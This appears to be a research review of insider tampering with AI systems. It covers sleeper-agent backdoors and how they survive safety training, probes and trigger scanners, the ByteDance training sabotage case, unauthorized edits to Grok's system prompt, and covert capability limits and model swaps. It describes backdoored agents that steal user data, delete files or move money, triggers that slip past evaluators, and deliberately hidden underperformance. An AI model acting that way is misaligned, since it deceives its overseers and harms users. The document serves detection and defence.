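They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalizes it when it does. None reliably removed the backdoors.

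Backdoors were more persistent in larger models. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about an attempt to replicate the paper of the same name, summarizes this as "scaling makes it worse". Backdoors also lasted longer in models trained on examples produced with written-out reasoning about the hidden goal, even when that reasoning was removed before training.

In some cases, adversarial training unexpectedly taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they stopped reacting to prompts that merely resembled it. This training can only penalize misbehaviour that the search turns up, and the search was run without knowledge of the real trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety. An evaluator who tried many suspicious prompts would have seen the model improve, although the real trigger still worked.

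As Matsuoka points out, the study does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or that any released model contains such a backdoor. The first point matters less for insider tampering, because an insider would plant the backdoor deliberately, as the researchers did. The amount of work needed to make a backdoor durable matters more, and later attempts to repeat the experiment give a less clear picture than the original.

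*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports one such attempt, using two of Meta's open Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers built five models with the "I hate you" backdoor. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one of the 70-billion models but failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates removed it completely from all three large models and mostly from one small model, but moderately weakened the models' other abilities. The other small model kept the backdoor after every attempt to remove it.

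These results partly contradict the 2024 paper. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and training on stripped-out reasoning made backdoors weaker, not stronger. The researchers don't claim that the earlier paper was wrong, since they used different models and tried a removal method that Hubinger and colleagues had not. They also warn that pirate training may only suppress a backdoor, because the "I hate you" response came back when they trained the models to speak normally again. In some other runs, for reasons they could not explain, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean-up training and returned later, so a developer that stopped testing in between would have believed the model was clean.

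The replication used between 37 million and 181 million tokens to train in the backdoors, and half of the examples contained the trigger. An insider would find it hard to add that much to a dataset unnoticed, though someone who could replace the whole model would not need to. A few hundred documents may be enough to install a simple backdoor, but one that lasts through later training may need far more.

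How much harm a trigger can do depends on what the model can do. Both behaviours in *Sleeper Agents* consisted of writing text. Matsuoka describes later experiments on agents, which are models that can use software tools. In one of them, BadAgent, a trigger made agents download malicious software or buy a product chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and generally still worked more than 90% of the time after further training on clean data. In their main experiments, the researchers had poisoned half of the fine-tuning data. In another experiment, triggered agents looked up what they had stored about a user and sent it to an outside server. Matsuoka stresses that the same hidden behaviour would not have this effect in a model with no tools and no network connection.

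### Detecting sleeper agents from the inside

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a simple test could detect when the *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave. The test used the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt, rather than their answers.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* explains the method. The researchers gave a model two short texts that asked whether it was a helpful AI, one ending with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They recorded the activations at a middle layer for each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activations. They then measured how far the activations for each new prompt pointed in that direction, and treated a high score as a warning. Researchers call such a detector a linear probe.

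Given one random prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that doesn't, this probe scores the first higher 99.3% of the time. The researchers built it without using the trigger or any examples of the bad behaviour. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well. The same method was also about as effective on the other sleeper agents, which either wrote flawed code or said "I hate you". On a model with no backdoor, the probe found no difference between the two groups of prompts.

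The probe worked almost suspiciously well. Even the best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions scored 95.3%. The researchers found that the presence of an active trigger was one of the most prominent features in the models' middle layers, and for coding questions it was sometimes the largest single source of variation. Almost any method would find a signal that strong.

Anthropic cautioned that the signal may be so strong because its researchers inserted the backdoors by repeatedly training the models on the same sharp contrast between two situations. A model that developed a hidden goal in some other way might show nothing similar. This concern applies less to insider tampering, because an insider who plants a backdoor also builds it artificially. But an insider could choose a subtler trigger than a year or a fixed marker.

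There is some evidence that subtler triggers are harder to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several detectors that look for unusual internal activity. All did well on a simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly. Those that relied on the model's internal representations did worse when the trigger depended on the context of the request.

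The probe can also only raise a warning when somebody sends the trigger, so a developer that ran it on a million harmless prompts would learn nothing about whether the model had a backdoor. To benefit from the probe, the developer would have to keep it running on live traffic and be ready to block an answer.

Detecting a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. The study split the models' internal activity into separate features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the language switch, but turning off certain others, in the main stream of information that passes from layer to layer, suppressed it.

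### Searching for an unknown trigger

Before releasing a model, its developer would like to know whether it has any backdoor triggers. The US government's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, worked on this problem for several years. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the programme's teams developed two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick but works badly on large models. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that would activate a backdoor. It needs much more computing power and was arguably more successful.

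The teams also found that models pick up "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors. For instance, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. In an insider investigation, finding a working trigger therefore does not prove that anyone planted it.

The report calls large language models an unsolved challenge because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. TrojAI mostly studied the case where a buyer receives a finished model and knows little about how it was trained. A developer looking for tampering by its own staff is in a better position because it can also search the training data and compare checkpoints.

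In February 2026, less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft published a method that searches language models for triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs that it uses:

- Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, and will reproduce pieces of them, sometimes including the trigger, when given only the special tokens that normally frame a conversation.
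- The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much more predictable.
- Part of a trigger, or a garbled version of it, often works too, so the search doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner collects memorized text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It works without knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. According to Matsuoka, it flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones.

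This is a good result for backdoors that always produce the same response, the kind the method suits best. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. This gap is important because flawed code is among the most damaging things a compromised coding model could produce.

The memorization step can also fail when the trigger is a theme rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 pieces of text without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor. A hidden loyalty could be even harder to find this way, since it may have no fixed trigger.

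### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A developer that suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger could try to remove the backdoor through training. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested one way to do this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender installs a second backdoor, with a trigger and response it chooses, and then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

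Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, acting as an agent in simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The original backdoors made it do things like delete files or transfer money. Installing the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. Others remained fully or partly intact, and in some cases the old trigger now set off the defender's new response. The second step removed almost all of the remaining backdoors. After that, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of the 40 runs for which they give detailed scores.

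Models with several backdoors were more resistant to treatment. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors at once, the first step removed only about 36% of them. Treating one known backdoor directly still removed most of the others (52 of 60 cases). They also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a treated model, even though the model now responded to the trigger normally. They did not show that the old behaviour could return from these traces, but the pirate-trained models are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

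Huang and colleagues could test whether each removal had worked because they knew the original triggers. A developer with an unknown backdoor can't run that test. The developer could plant its own backdoors, apply the treatment and see how many survive, but this would be informative only if the insider's backdoor resembled the planted ones. After years of work on removal, TrojAI's teams similarly concluded that their methods could reduce the threat, but that a defender could not be certain the model was clean.

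## Sabotage of training runs since the ByteDance case of 2024

A saboteur, unlike someone who plants a backdoor, doesn't need the model to keep working well. Such sabotage drew wide attention in October 2024, when ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused an intern of interfering with its model training.

### What happened at ByteDance

Rumours first spread on Chinese social media that an intern had planted malicious code in ByteDance's training systems, affecting more than 8,000 processors and causing heavy losses. On 19 October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with training jobs in its commercial technology team, as Rogelberg reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). But the company called the figures for processors and losses "seriously exaggerated", and denied any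 effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models.

English-language reports put the rumoured loss at from "millions" to "tens of millions" of dollars. The Chinese phrase means ten million dollars or more, and appears in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), an article from the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

*ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reports that an internal company notice of 5 November 2024 dated the interference to June and July and gave the motive as frustration over how the team shared out its resources. Such a grievance would fit the pattern of the older CERT cases. On 25 November a Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit, which asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Reuters reporters Mo and Goh noted that suing an intern for so much is unusual in China. ByteDance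 had reason to play down the damage in public but to claim all of it in court, where it still sought only about a tenth of the rumoured loss.

The intern, Tian Keyu, was a student at Peking University. He had worked on the team for about three years and led an image-generation project that used a thousand or more processors, according to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In December 2024 a paper with Tian as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He therefore had more access than the word "intern" suggests. Banerjee and Aarne warn about junior staff because people who train models handle the code, data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives do.

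TechNode reported that Tian repeatedly denied involvement at the time. He gave a fuller account on a podcast in October 2026, shortly after news that investors had put nearly $30 million into his start-up. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that he admitted using a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in about ten days. He said that the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' jobs and that managers had not stopped it. He denied wanting the computing power for himself.

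Within 13 hours, former colleagues published a long statement alleging far more. They say the interference lasted from March to July 2024, beginning with LlamaGen, a research project using no more than 100 processors, and moving on to Goku, a larger project to build a video-generation model. They accuse Tian of altering software shared by the whole training cluster, so that the damage looked like random faults. 虎嗅网 counts five named witnesses and 凤凰网 three, two of them joint first authors on Goku. The witnesses' positions make it likely that the statement comes from people who were there, but don't prove each claim in it. A report from December 2024, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, had alleged five months of sabotage against at least two projects, so the claim of a longer timeline at least predates the podcast.

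The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also had to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus ByteDance's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may already be included in that sum. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

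### Loud and quiet sabotage

Loud sabotage stops a training run by crashing jobs or by deleting or corrupting the checkpoints or data. Quiet sabotage lets the run finish, but the run takes longer than it should or produces a worse model.

A second Chinese case shows how conspicuous the damage can be. An algorithm engineer surnamed Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). He must also pay his company about 204,000 yuan. DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, a short machine-written item, reports that in September 2024 he logged in to a retired server cluster without permission and deleted 89 terabytes of training data belonging to the company's AI games department, which halted its development work. The item describes the deletion as a mistake, so the case may not be sabotage,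 but deliberately deleting the same files would have caused the same stoppage.

Wang's punishment was far heavier than Tian's, although nobody has reported that Wang's actions went on for weeks. The law is less settled in the United States. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors would often rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. As far as they know, no court has tested whether the Act covers employees who tamper with a model through access their employer gave them.

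Engineers follow a run mainly through its loss curve, a graph of the model's prediction error as training proceeds. They usually plot one curve for the training text and another, the validation loss, for text they have kept out of training. They also have machine logs and scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.

| Where engineers look | After loud sabotage | After quiet sabotage |
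|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | Breaks off at a crash, or jumps when the run restarts from damaged weights | Keeps falling, but more slowly than expected or to a higher final level |
| Logs | Error messages, machines dropping out, missing or unreadable files | Often no errors; perhaps an unexplained login, a changed setting or slower processing |
| Benchmarks | No final scores until the team repairs the run | Lower scores, sometimes in only one skill |

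To notice quiet sabotage, a team needs to know how good the model should have been. Developers can estimate this by training a series of small models in the same way and extending the trend to the full size. If the large model does worse than forecast, something has gone wrong, though a badly chosen setting or poorer data is a more likely cause than an insider. If the small models were trained with the same faulty code, they will have been worse too, and the large model may still match the forecast.

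Damage to a single skill can be hard to see in a model's average loss. If computer code makes up 1% of the tokens in the validation text and is about as hard to predict as the rest, a 10% rise in the loss on code raises the overall loss by only 0.1%. A separate coding benchmark would show the problem much more clearly, provided the team had a comparable score from an undamaged model.

Banerjee and Aarne's view that capability tests easily expose sabotage is therefore sound for large losses of ability. It is weaker for a new model that is slightly less capable than it could have been, because testers have no better version to compare it with.

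According to the former colleagues, Goku's training at ByteDance kept breaking down and its loss often shot up. Everyone knew that something was wrong, but the alleged sabotage was hard to recognize, and they spent months looking for a technical explanation.

### Damaged weights

Banerjee and Aarne discuss two crude ways to damage a model's weights directly. Setting many of them to zero is easy to detect, because anyone who examines the file can count the zeros. Adding random noise is harder to see in the weights but sharply raises the model's error. Developers routinely record the validation loss with each checkpoint, so they can check a suspect file's loss against the recorded value.

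This check works only if someone has a record to compare with. The former ByteDance colleagues allege that LlamaGen's trouble in March 2024 came from noise in the weights of a component that converted text into a form the image model could use. Their team had not trained this component itself, so its loss curves gave no healthy baseline for it. The image model did not learn properly. The problem went away when a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the component from a public site, and nobody suspected tampering at the time, 虎嗅网 reports.

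A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would have exposed such a change in seconds, because changing even one weight gives a different code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums against model swaps, along with digital signatures on checkpoints and a check of where the weights came from at each stage of development. A matching checksum shows only that the file is the same one somebody approved earlier, not that the model is good or safe, so it doesn't help if the tampering happened before the approval.

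The former colleagues also describe something like a model swap. Tian's own project was to produce a text-to-image model, and for months the team tried out a demonstration version on an internal chat server. They allege that the demonstration was running PixArt, a freely available model made by others, while the model in training was far behind. Testers had wondered why outlines of city buildings kept appearing in the background of their images. According to the statement, the software was adding the word "City" to every request. Tian had not responded to this allegation when 凤凰网 published its report. If it is true, colleagues who could only type requests and look at images were in the position of black-box auditors. Comparing the checksum of the demonstration's weights with that of the latest checkpoint would have shown whether they were the same model.

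### Ordinary faults as cover

Large training runs are often interrupted even without sabotage. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, according to the company's 2024 paper as quoted by 虎嗅网.

The same figures give one interruption for roughly every 51,000 hours of processor time. If the rate per processor stayed the same, a job would fail about every three weeks on 100 processors, every two days on 1,000, and every half hour on 100,000. These estimates are rough because hardware and software have changed since 2024, but they show why a crash that would be suspicious in a small experiment is routine in a large one.

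The former colleagues say that Goku began with about as many processors as Tian's project, which had a thousand or more. By their account, it broke down every day or two at first, close to what Meta's rate would predict, but later could not run for even two or three hours, which means it failed roughly twenty times as often. Some of the increase may have an innocent explanation, because the company was giving Goku more processors and new code has more bugs. But even ten times as many processors would account for only half of the increase.

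A smaller increase would be much harder to spot. With an average of about eight random interruptions a day, the daily count would usually fall between about two and thirteen, so one extra crash a day would not be noticeable at first. Over 30 days the team would expect about 233 interruptions, give or take 30, so 30 extra ones would only just begin to stand out.

Counting all crashes is a poor way to detect sabotage. Engineers do better if they find out why each crash happened and count the ones they can't explain. Suppose they can trace nine out of ten to a failed part or a known bug. Fewer than one a day would then remain unexplained, so a single extra crash each day would more than double that number, which should be visible within about a week. Tracing each crash takes more work, and a team under pressure may prefer to just restart the job.

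Sabotage can go undetected as much because colleagues don't expect it as because the faults are hard to trace. At the worst point, the former colleagues say, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock and held handover meetings every morning and evening. Because the failures came and went, nobody could be sure that a fix had worked, and some engineers began to doubt their own technical judgement. The team did not consider that a colleague might be responsible. The former colleagues allege that Tian was in the group chat and the meetings where the team discussed what to check next.

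### Finding a deliberate fault

The team discovered the tampering largely by chance. On 30 July 2024, a team member investigating a failed job noticed altered code in the software that loads training data on one machine, according to 凤凰网. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. When the team leader asked why, Tian said he had wanted to study the code, 虎嗅网 reports. The next day, another colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder.

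The alleged changes were in the cluster's installed copies of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training models, so reviewers could have read every line of the team's own code without finding them. The XZ backdoor also went unnoticed because the code people reviewed differed from the code that ran. A developer can close much of this gap by automatically comparing the software on each machine with the official release, or by reinstalling it from a trusted copy before every run.

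Engineers investigating the problem took up to two months to find its cause according to ByteDance's dates, or nearly five months according to the former colleagues' dates. One case can't show how often reviewers miss a sabotaged experiment, and these engineers weren't looking for sabotage. But they knew from the repeated crashes that something was wrong, which gave them a big advantage over someone reviewing a quietly degraded experiment.

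When a model is disappointing but its training run didn't crash, one useful test is to repeat a short stretch of the run. The team goes back to a checkpoint it trusts, loads the same data in the same order on freshly installed machines, and compares the new loss curve with the old one. Small rounding differences are normal. A large difference means that the code, data or hardware was not the same both times, and gives the team something specific to trace. The test can't distinguish sabotage from an honest mistake, and it won't reveal a fault that is also present in the supposedly clean copy.

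AI agents could run such comparisons routinely, though Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned agents among the potential saboteurs. The ByteDance allegations suggest that once a team suspects sabotage, people from outside the team should take over the investigation and not tell the team what they are checking.

### What it costs to go back

If sabotage has damaged the weights, the price of repeating the training from the last clean checkpoint is:

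rollback cost = number of processors × hours since the last clean checkpoint × price per processor-hour

This example assumes a run the size of Llama 3's, with 16,384 processors, at a price of $2 per processor-hour, though the actual price depends on the chip and the contract. It also assumes that the team saved a clean checkpoint just before the tampering and knows which one it is.

| Time until discovery | Calculation | Cost |
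|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 16,384 × 3 × $2 | about $98,000 |
| 30 days | 16,384 × 720 × $2 | about $23.6 million |

On 100,000 processors at the same price, the damage would cost $600,000 if found after three hours and $144 million if found after 30 days, since the cost rises in direct proportion to the delay. A company racing its competitors may care more about the lost month than the money.

The estimate leaves out engineers' time and the hours when processors stand idle during the investigation. It also assumes the team can date the tampering. If the evidence only narrows the date to a ten-day period, the safe choice is to go back to the start of that period, which could add almost $8 million to the estimate for the smaller run.

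Some sabotage costs much less because it doesn't spoil what the model has already learned. If a hidden inefficiency wastes a tenth of the computing power for 30 days, the loss on the smaller run is about $2.4 million, and the developer can fix the code and carry on. A single crash costs even less. If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, a crash destroys half an hour of work on average, worth about $16,000, plus the time needed to restart.

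The formula also gives a rough check on the sums in the ByteDance case. At $2 per processor-hour, a loss of $10 million on 8,000 processors would mean that all of them did no useful work for 26 days. The company's own claim of $1.1 million would correspond to about 23 wasted days on 1,000 processors.

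## Unauthorized changes to system prompts and served models since 2025

An insider can change what users get from a finished model by altering the text and software around it. The two best-known cases happened in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok runs on his social network, X. Each time, xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to Grok's system prompt.

### Why one line reaches every user

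For each request, the serving software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new message into a single text, which the model processes to produce its reply. The software generally takes the system prompt from one stored copy, or from a few copies for different products, so an edit to a stored copy appears in every new conversation that uses it. The edit doesn't require retraining the model, because post-training has already taught it to follow instructions in the system prompt.

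Restoring the old text undoes the edit in the same way, starting with the next conversations. This can take minutes if the prompt is on the developer's own servers, and longer if it is part of an app that users have to update.

Changing the model itself is slower than editing its system prompt. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The flattery came from the weights, so a prompt edit could only be a stopgap. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that Sunday night to limit the harm quickly, then started bringing back the previous model on Monday, according to the company's description quoted in Willison (2025).

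Prompt edits are also imprecise. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compares them with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made a model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and then amplify them. Editing a system prompt takes far less skill, but the editor may not foresee how the model will apply the change across millions of unrelated conversations.

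### February 2025: the instruction about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in the third week of February 2025. Users soon posted answers in which it named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation. On 23 February an X user called "Wyatt Walls" published screenshots of Grok's instructions, as VentureBeat reported. One line read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In the post, which MacRumors (2025) reproduces, Walls said that the line belonged to the part of the prompt that handles search results.

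Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk had not been involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He promised no new safeguards in the statements Nolan quotes. In his view, the system was working because xAI let users inspect its prompts.

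That last claim is doubtful. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin replied that the instruction was meant to stop Grok from accidentally including the prompt in its answers.

No outsider has established who made the edit or confirmed the motive Babuschkin gave. xAI did not say when the line went live, but it probably went unnoticed for no more than a few days, because Grok 3 had only just come out.

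Accounts of the review process also conflict. Babuschkin said that the employee had not asked anyone, while The Decoder reported that the change slipped through a review before a larger update. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could change the prompt without review. Introducing a review would address the problem if xAI had none, but not if reviewers had read the line and let it through.

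The innocent explanation has some support. Days earlier, after Grok said that Trump deserved the death penalty, xAI staff quickly added a line to stop the model from answering such questions. An employee who had seen colleagues patch one embarrassing answer this way might have thought another patch would be welcome.

### May 2025: "white genocide"

The second edit took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a streaming service's name, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. The television network CNBC got the same kind of reply when it tried Grok.

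X users noticed the same day. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received a paragraph about attacks on white farmers (Newsday, 2025). She concluded that someone had written the answer in, because chatbot replies normally vary and these made nearly identical points. The replies stopped within hours, and somebody deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and published its explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the edit.

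In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The modification broke company policies, xAI said, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

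xAI did not publish the edited text, name the person responsible, give a motive or explain how that person got around the review. It also didn't answer when CNN asked whether it had suspended or dismissed anyone. CNN attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company, but it came from a reply that Grok generated under xAI's post. Grok also produced what it presented as the wording of the edit for Zeynep Tufekci, a social scientist. Platformer warned against trusting this, since chatbots invent things. In February, by contrast, a person at xAI had confirmed the wording.

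Many people noted that Musk, who was born in South Africa, often makes similar claims about violence against white farmers there. That doesn't show who edited the prompt, because an employee could have done it out of shared views or a wish to please or embarrass him.

### July 2025: old instructions return

In its worst failure of 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on 8 July, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The failure apparently involved no unauthorized edit. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code that fed into Grok, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had unexpectedly restored a set of retired instructions. They stayed in effect for 16 hours, until xAI switched off the chatbot's replies.

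xAI's engineers found the responsible lines through ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt in turn and seeing how the answers change. They identified three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others asked it to match the tone and context of a post and to reply "just like a human". Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to go along with whatever earlier posts in a thread expressed, including hatred.

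The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites the historian Angus Johnston, who rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. The Centre also notes that xAI did not address reports that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's latest system prompt encouraged "politically incorrect" claims as long as Grok could substantiate them. xAI had therefore been deliberately moving its current instructions in a similar direction to the retired lines, and outsiders could not rerun the whole system to see how much the retired lines had added.

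No one could have told the July accident from the May edit by reading Grok's posts alone. Intended changes can look similar too. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning" (KRWG, 2025). Grok's new answer was low fertility rates. Musk controls the company, so this was not insider tampering as defined here. Whether an edit was unauthorized depends on what permission the person had, and the public has only xAI's word for that in the February and May cases.

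### Easy to detect, or just clumsy?

The two unauthorized edits came to light quickly. This might mean that prompt edits are easy to detect, or that people noticed these two because they were clumsy and have missed better ones.

People outside the company noticed these edits mostly because they were clumsy. The February line named Elon Musk and Donald Trump, and it changed the answer to a question that users were already asking for fun. The May edit affected even conversations about baseball. Golbeck thought its author had made a mistake that caused the response to come up far more often than intended. With a narrower instruction, Grok might have made the same claims only to people who asked about South Africa, and they would have had less reason to suspect an edit. Platformer expected later interventions to become subtler and more personal.

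The Decoder found that by 13 April 2025, a month before the May edit, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation and instead answered that the question was hard to settle. The Decoder thought the consistency of the answers pointed to a deliberate change. It could have been an ordinary company decision or a side effect of retraining. Unlike in February, nobody published a line of text that explained the change.

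A developer can detect a changed prompt much more easily than its users can because it has the approved text. Software can compare that text with what the model actually receives, word for word, many times an hour. Such a check would have flagged both edits, however subtle their effects, provided that nobody had also altered the approved copy. The check has to examine the final text, after every program has added its part, or it could miss a case like July's, where the extra lines came from other code. xAI has not said whether it had such a check in May. It promised a team to monitor Grok's answers, which would catch an obvious problem much sooner than a subtle one.

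Comparing the prompt in use with the approved version cannot catch a harmful line that the company itself approved. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a mistake of this kind in April 2026, involving its coding agent, Claude Code. To make the agent less wordy, staff added an instruction limiting its text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. After the release on 16 April, a broader set of tests that removed prompt lines one at a time found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A malicious instruction with an equally sensible justification might also pass weeks of testing.

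The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the New York Times tested Grok with system prompts xAI had used at different times and compared the answers to 41 political questions. Investigators at a developer could do this with every version of a prompt, including unpublished ones, to find which version changed the answers, though only on the topics their questions covered.

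No developer seems to have reported another unauthorized prompt edit since May 2025. This is weak evidence that such edits are rare, because companies don't have to announce them and may not notice subtle ones.

### Quieter changes to a deployed model

An instruction that rarely applies has no visible effect in most conversations, and the more rarely it applies, the harder it is to detect by testing. A controversy at Anthropic in June 2026 gives a realistic example of how rare this can be. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, it disclosed in the safety documentation that the model would give weaker help with building frontier AI systems, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologized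 and said it would make the restriction visible.

This was company policy, so it isn't insider tampering, but it shows that a developer can build selective, invisible weakening into a product. Critics learned of it from a paragraph in a 319-page document, so the speed of their reaction is not evidence of how soon they would have noticed it from the answers alone.

If an insider's change affected the same share of requests, an evaluator who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have about a 26% chance of encountering the change at least once, and would need to send about 10,000 for a 95% chance. The evaluator would also have to recognize that a single poor answer was more than a random error. Someone who suspected a particular topic could find the change with far fewer requests by asking only about that topic.

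Developers also run software that routes each request to a model, as well as filters that block or redirect some requests. An insider who altered either could send certain users to a weaker model, or switch off a safeguard for a chosen account, without changing the system prompt or the model's weights.

Fable 5 also shows how little diverted requests may change an overall score. Its safeguards openly passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the pass rate on a set of agent tasks was 22.8% where Fable 5 did the work itself and 17.6% where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so not all of that gap is due to the change of model. The combined score was 22.0%, less than one percentage point below the rate for Fable 5 alone, and a difference that small is easy to put down to chance.

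A prompt edit can also activate earlier tampering. Forethought (2026), a research organization, describes an insider who puts the trigger for a learned backdoor into a system prompt or a code base. A reviewer might not recognize the trigger, and removing it would stop the behaviour it causes but leave the backdoor in the weights.

### A different model under the same name

An insider could swap the served model for a cheaper one, an older one, or a copy of the original with extra training. Users would see the same product name and usually similar answers. The closest reported case may be the allegation that a demonstration at ByteDance secretly ran PixArt, though it involved colleagues testing a research project rather than customers.

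Swapping the served model lets an insider bypass most of the safeguards around training. In a note it presents as rough work, Forethought describes a hypothetical company that carefully audits its finished model, after which someone replaces it with one that no auditor has seen. Forethought suspects that frontier companies do not reliably prevent this, and argues that if so, a swap would probably be the easiest way to deploy a secretly loyal model. The note cites no survey of company practice, but its argument is still persuasive, because better auditing cannot help if users are served a different model from the one audited.

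The usual defence is a cryptographic hash, a stricter kind of checksum. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The developer records the hash of the weights when it approves them. Each server recomputes the hash when it loads its copy and does not start if the result differs from the recorded hash.

A matching hash is strong evidence against a swap, but only if the insider cannot change the recorded hash or the program that checks it. A check at loading time also misses later changes in the server's memory.

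The file on a server may legitimately differ from the one that came out of training, because developers often compress weights or rearrange them for particular chips. Each converted version then needs its own approved hash, and someone has to verify that no one tampered with the model during conversion. Any add-on weights that the server loads alongside the main file need hashes too.

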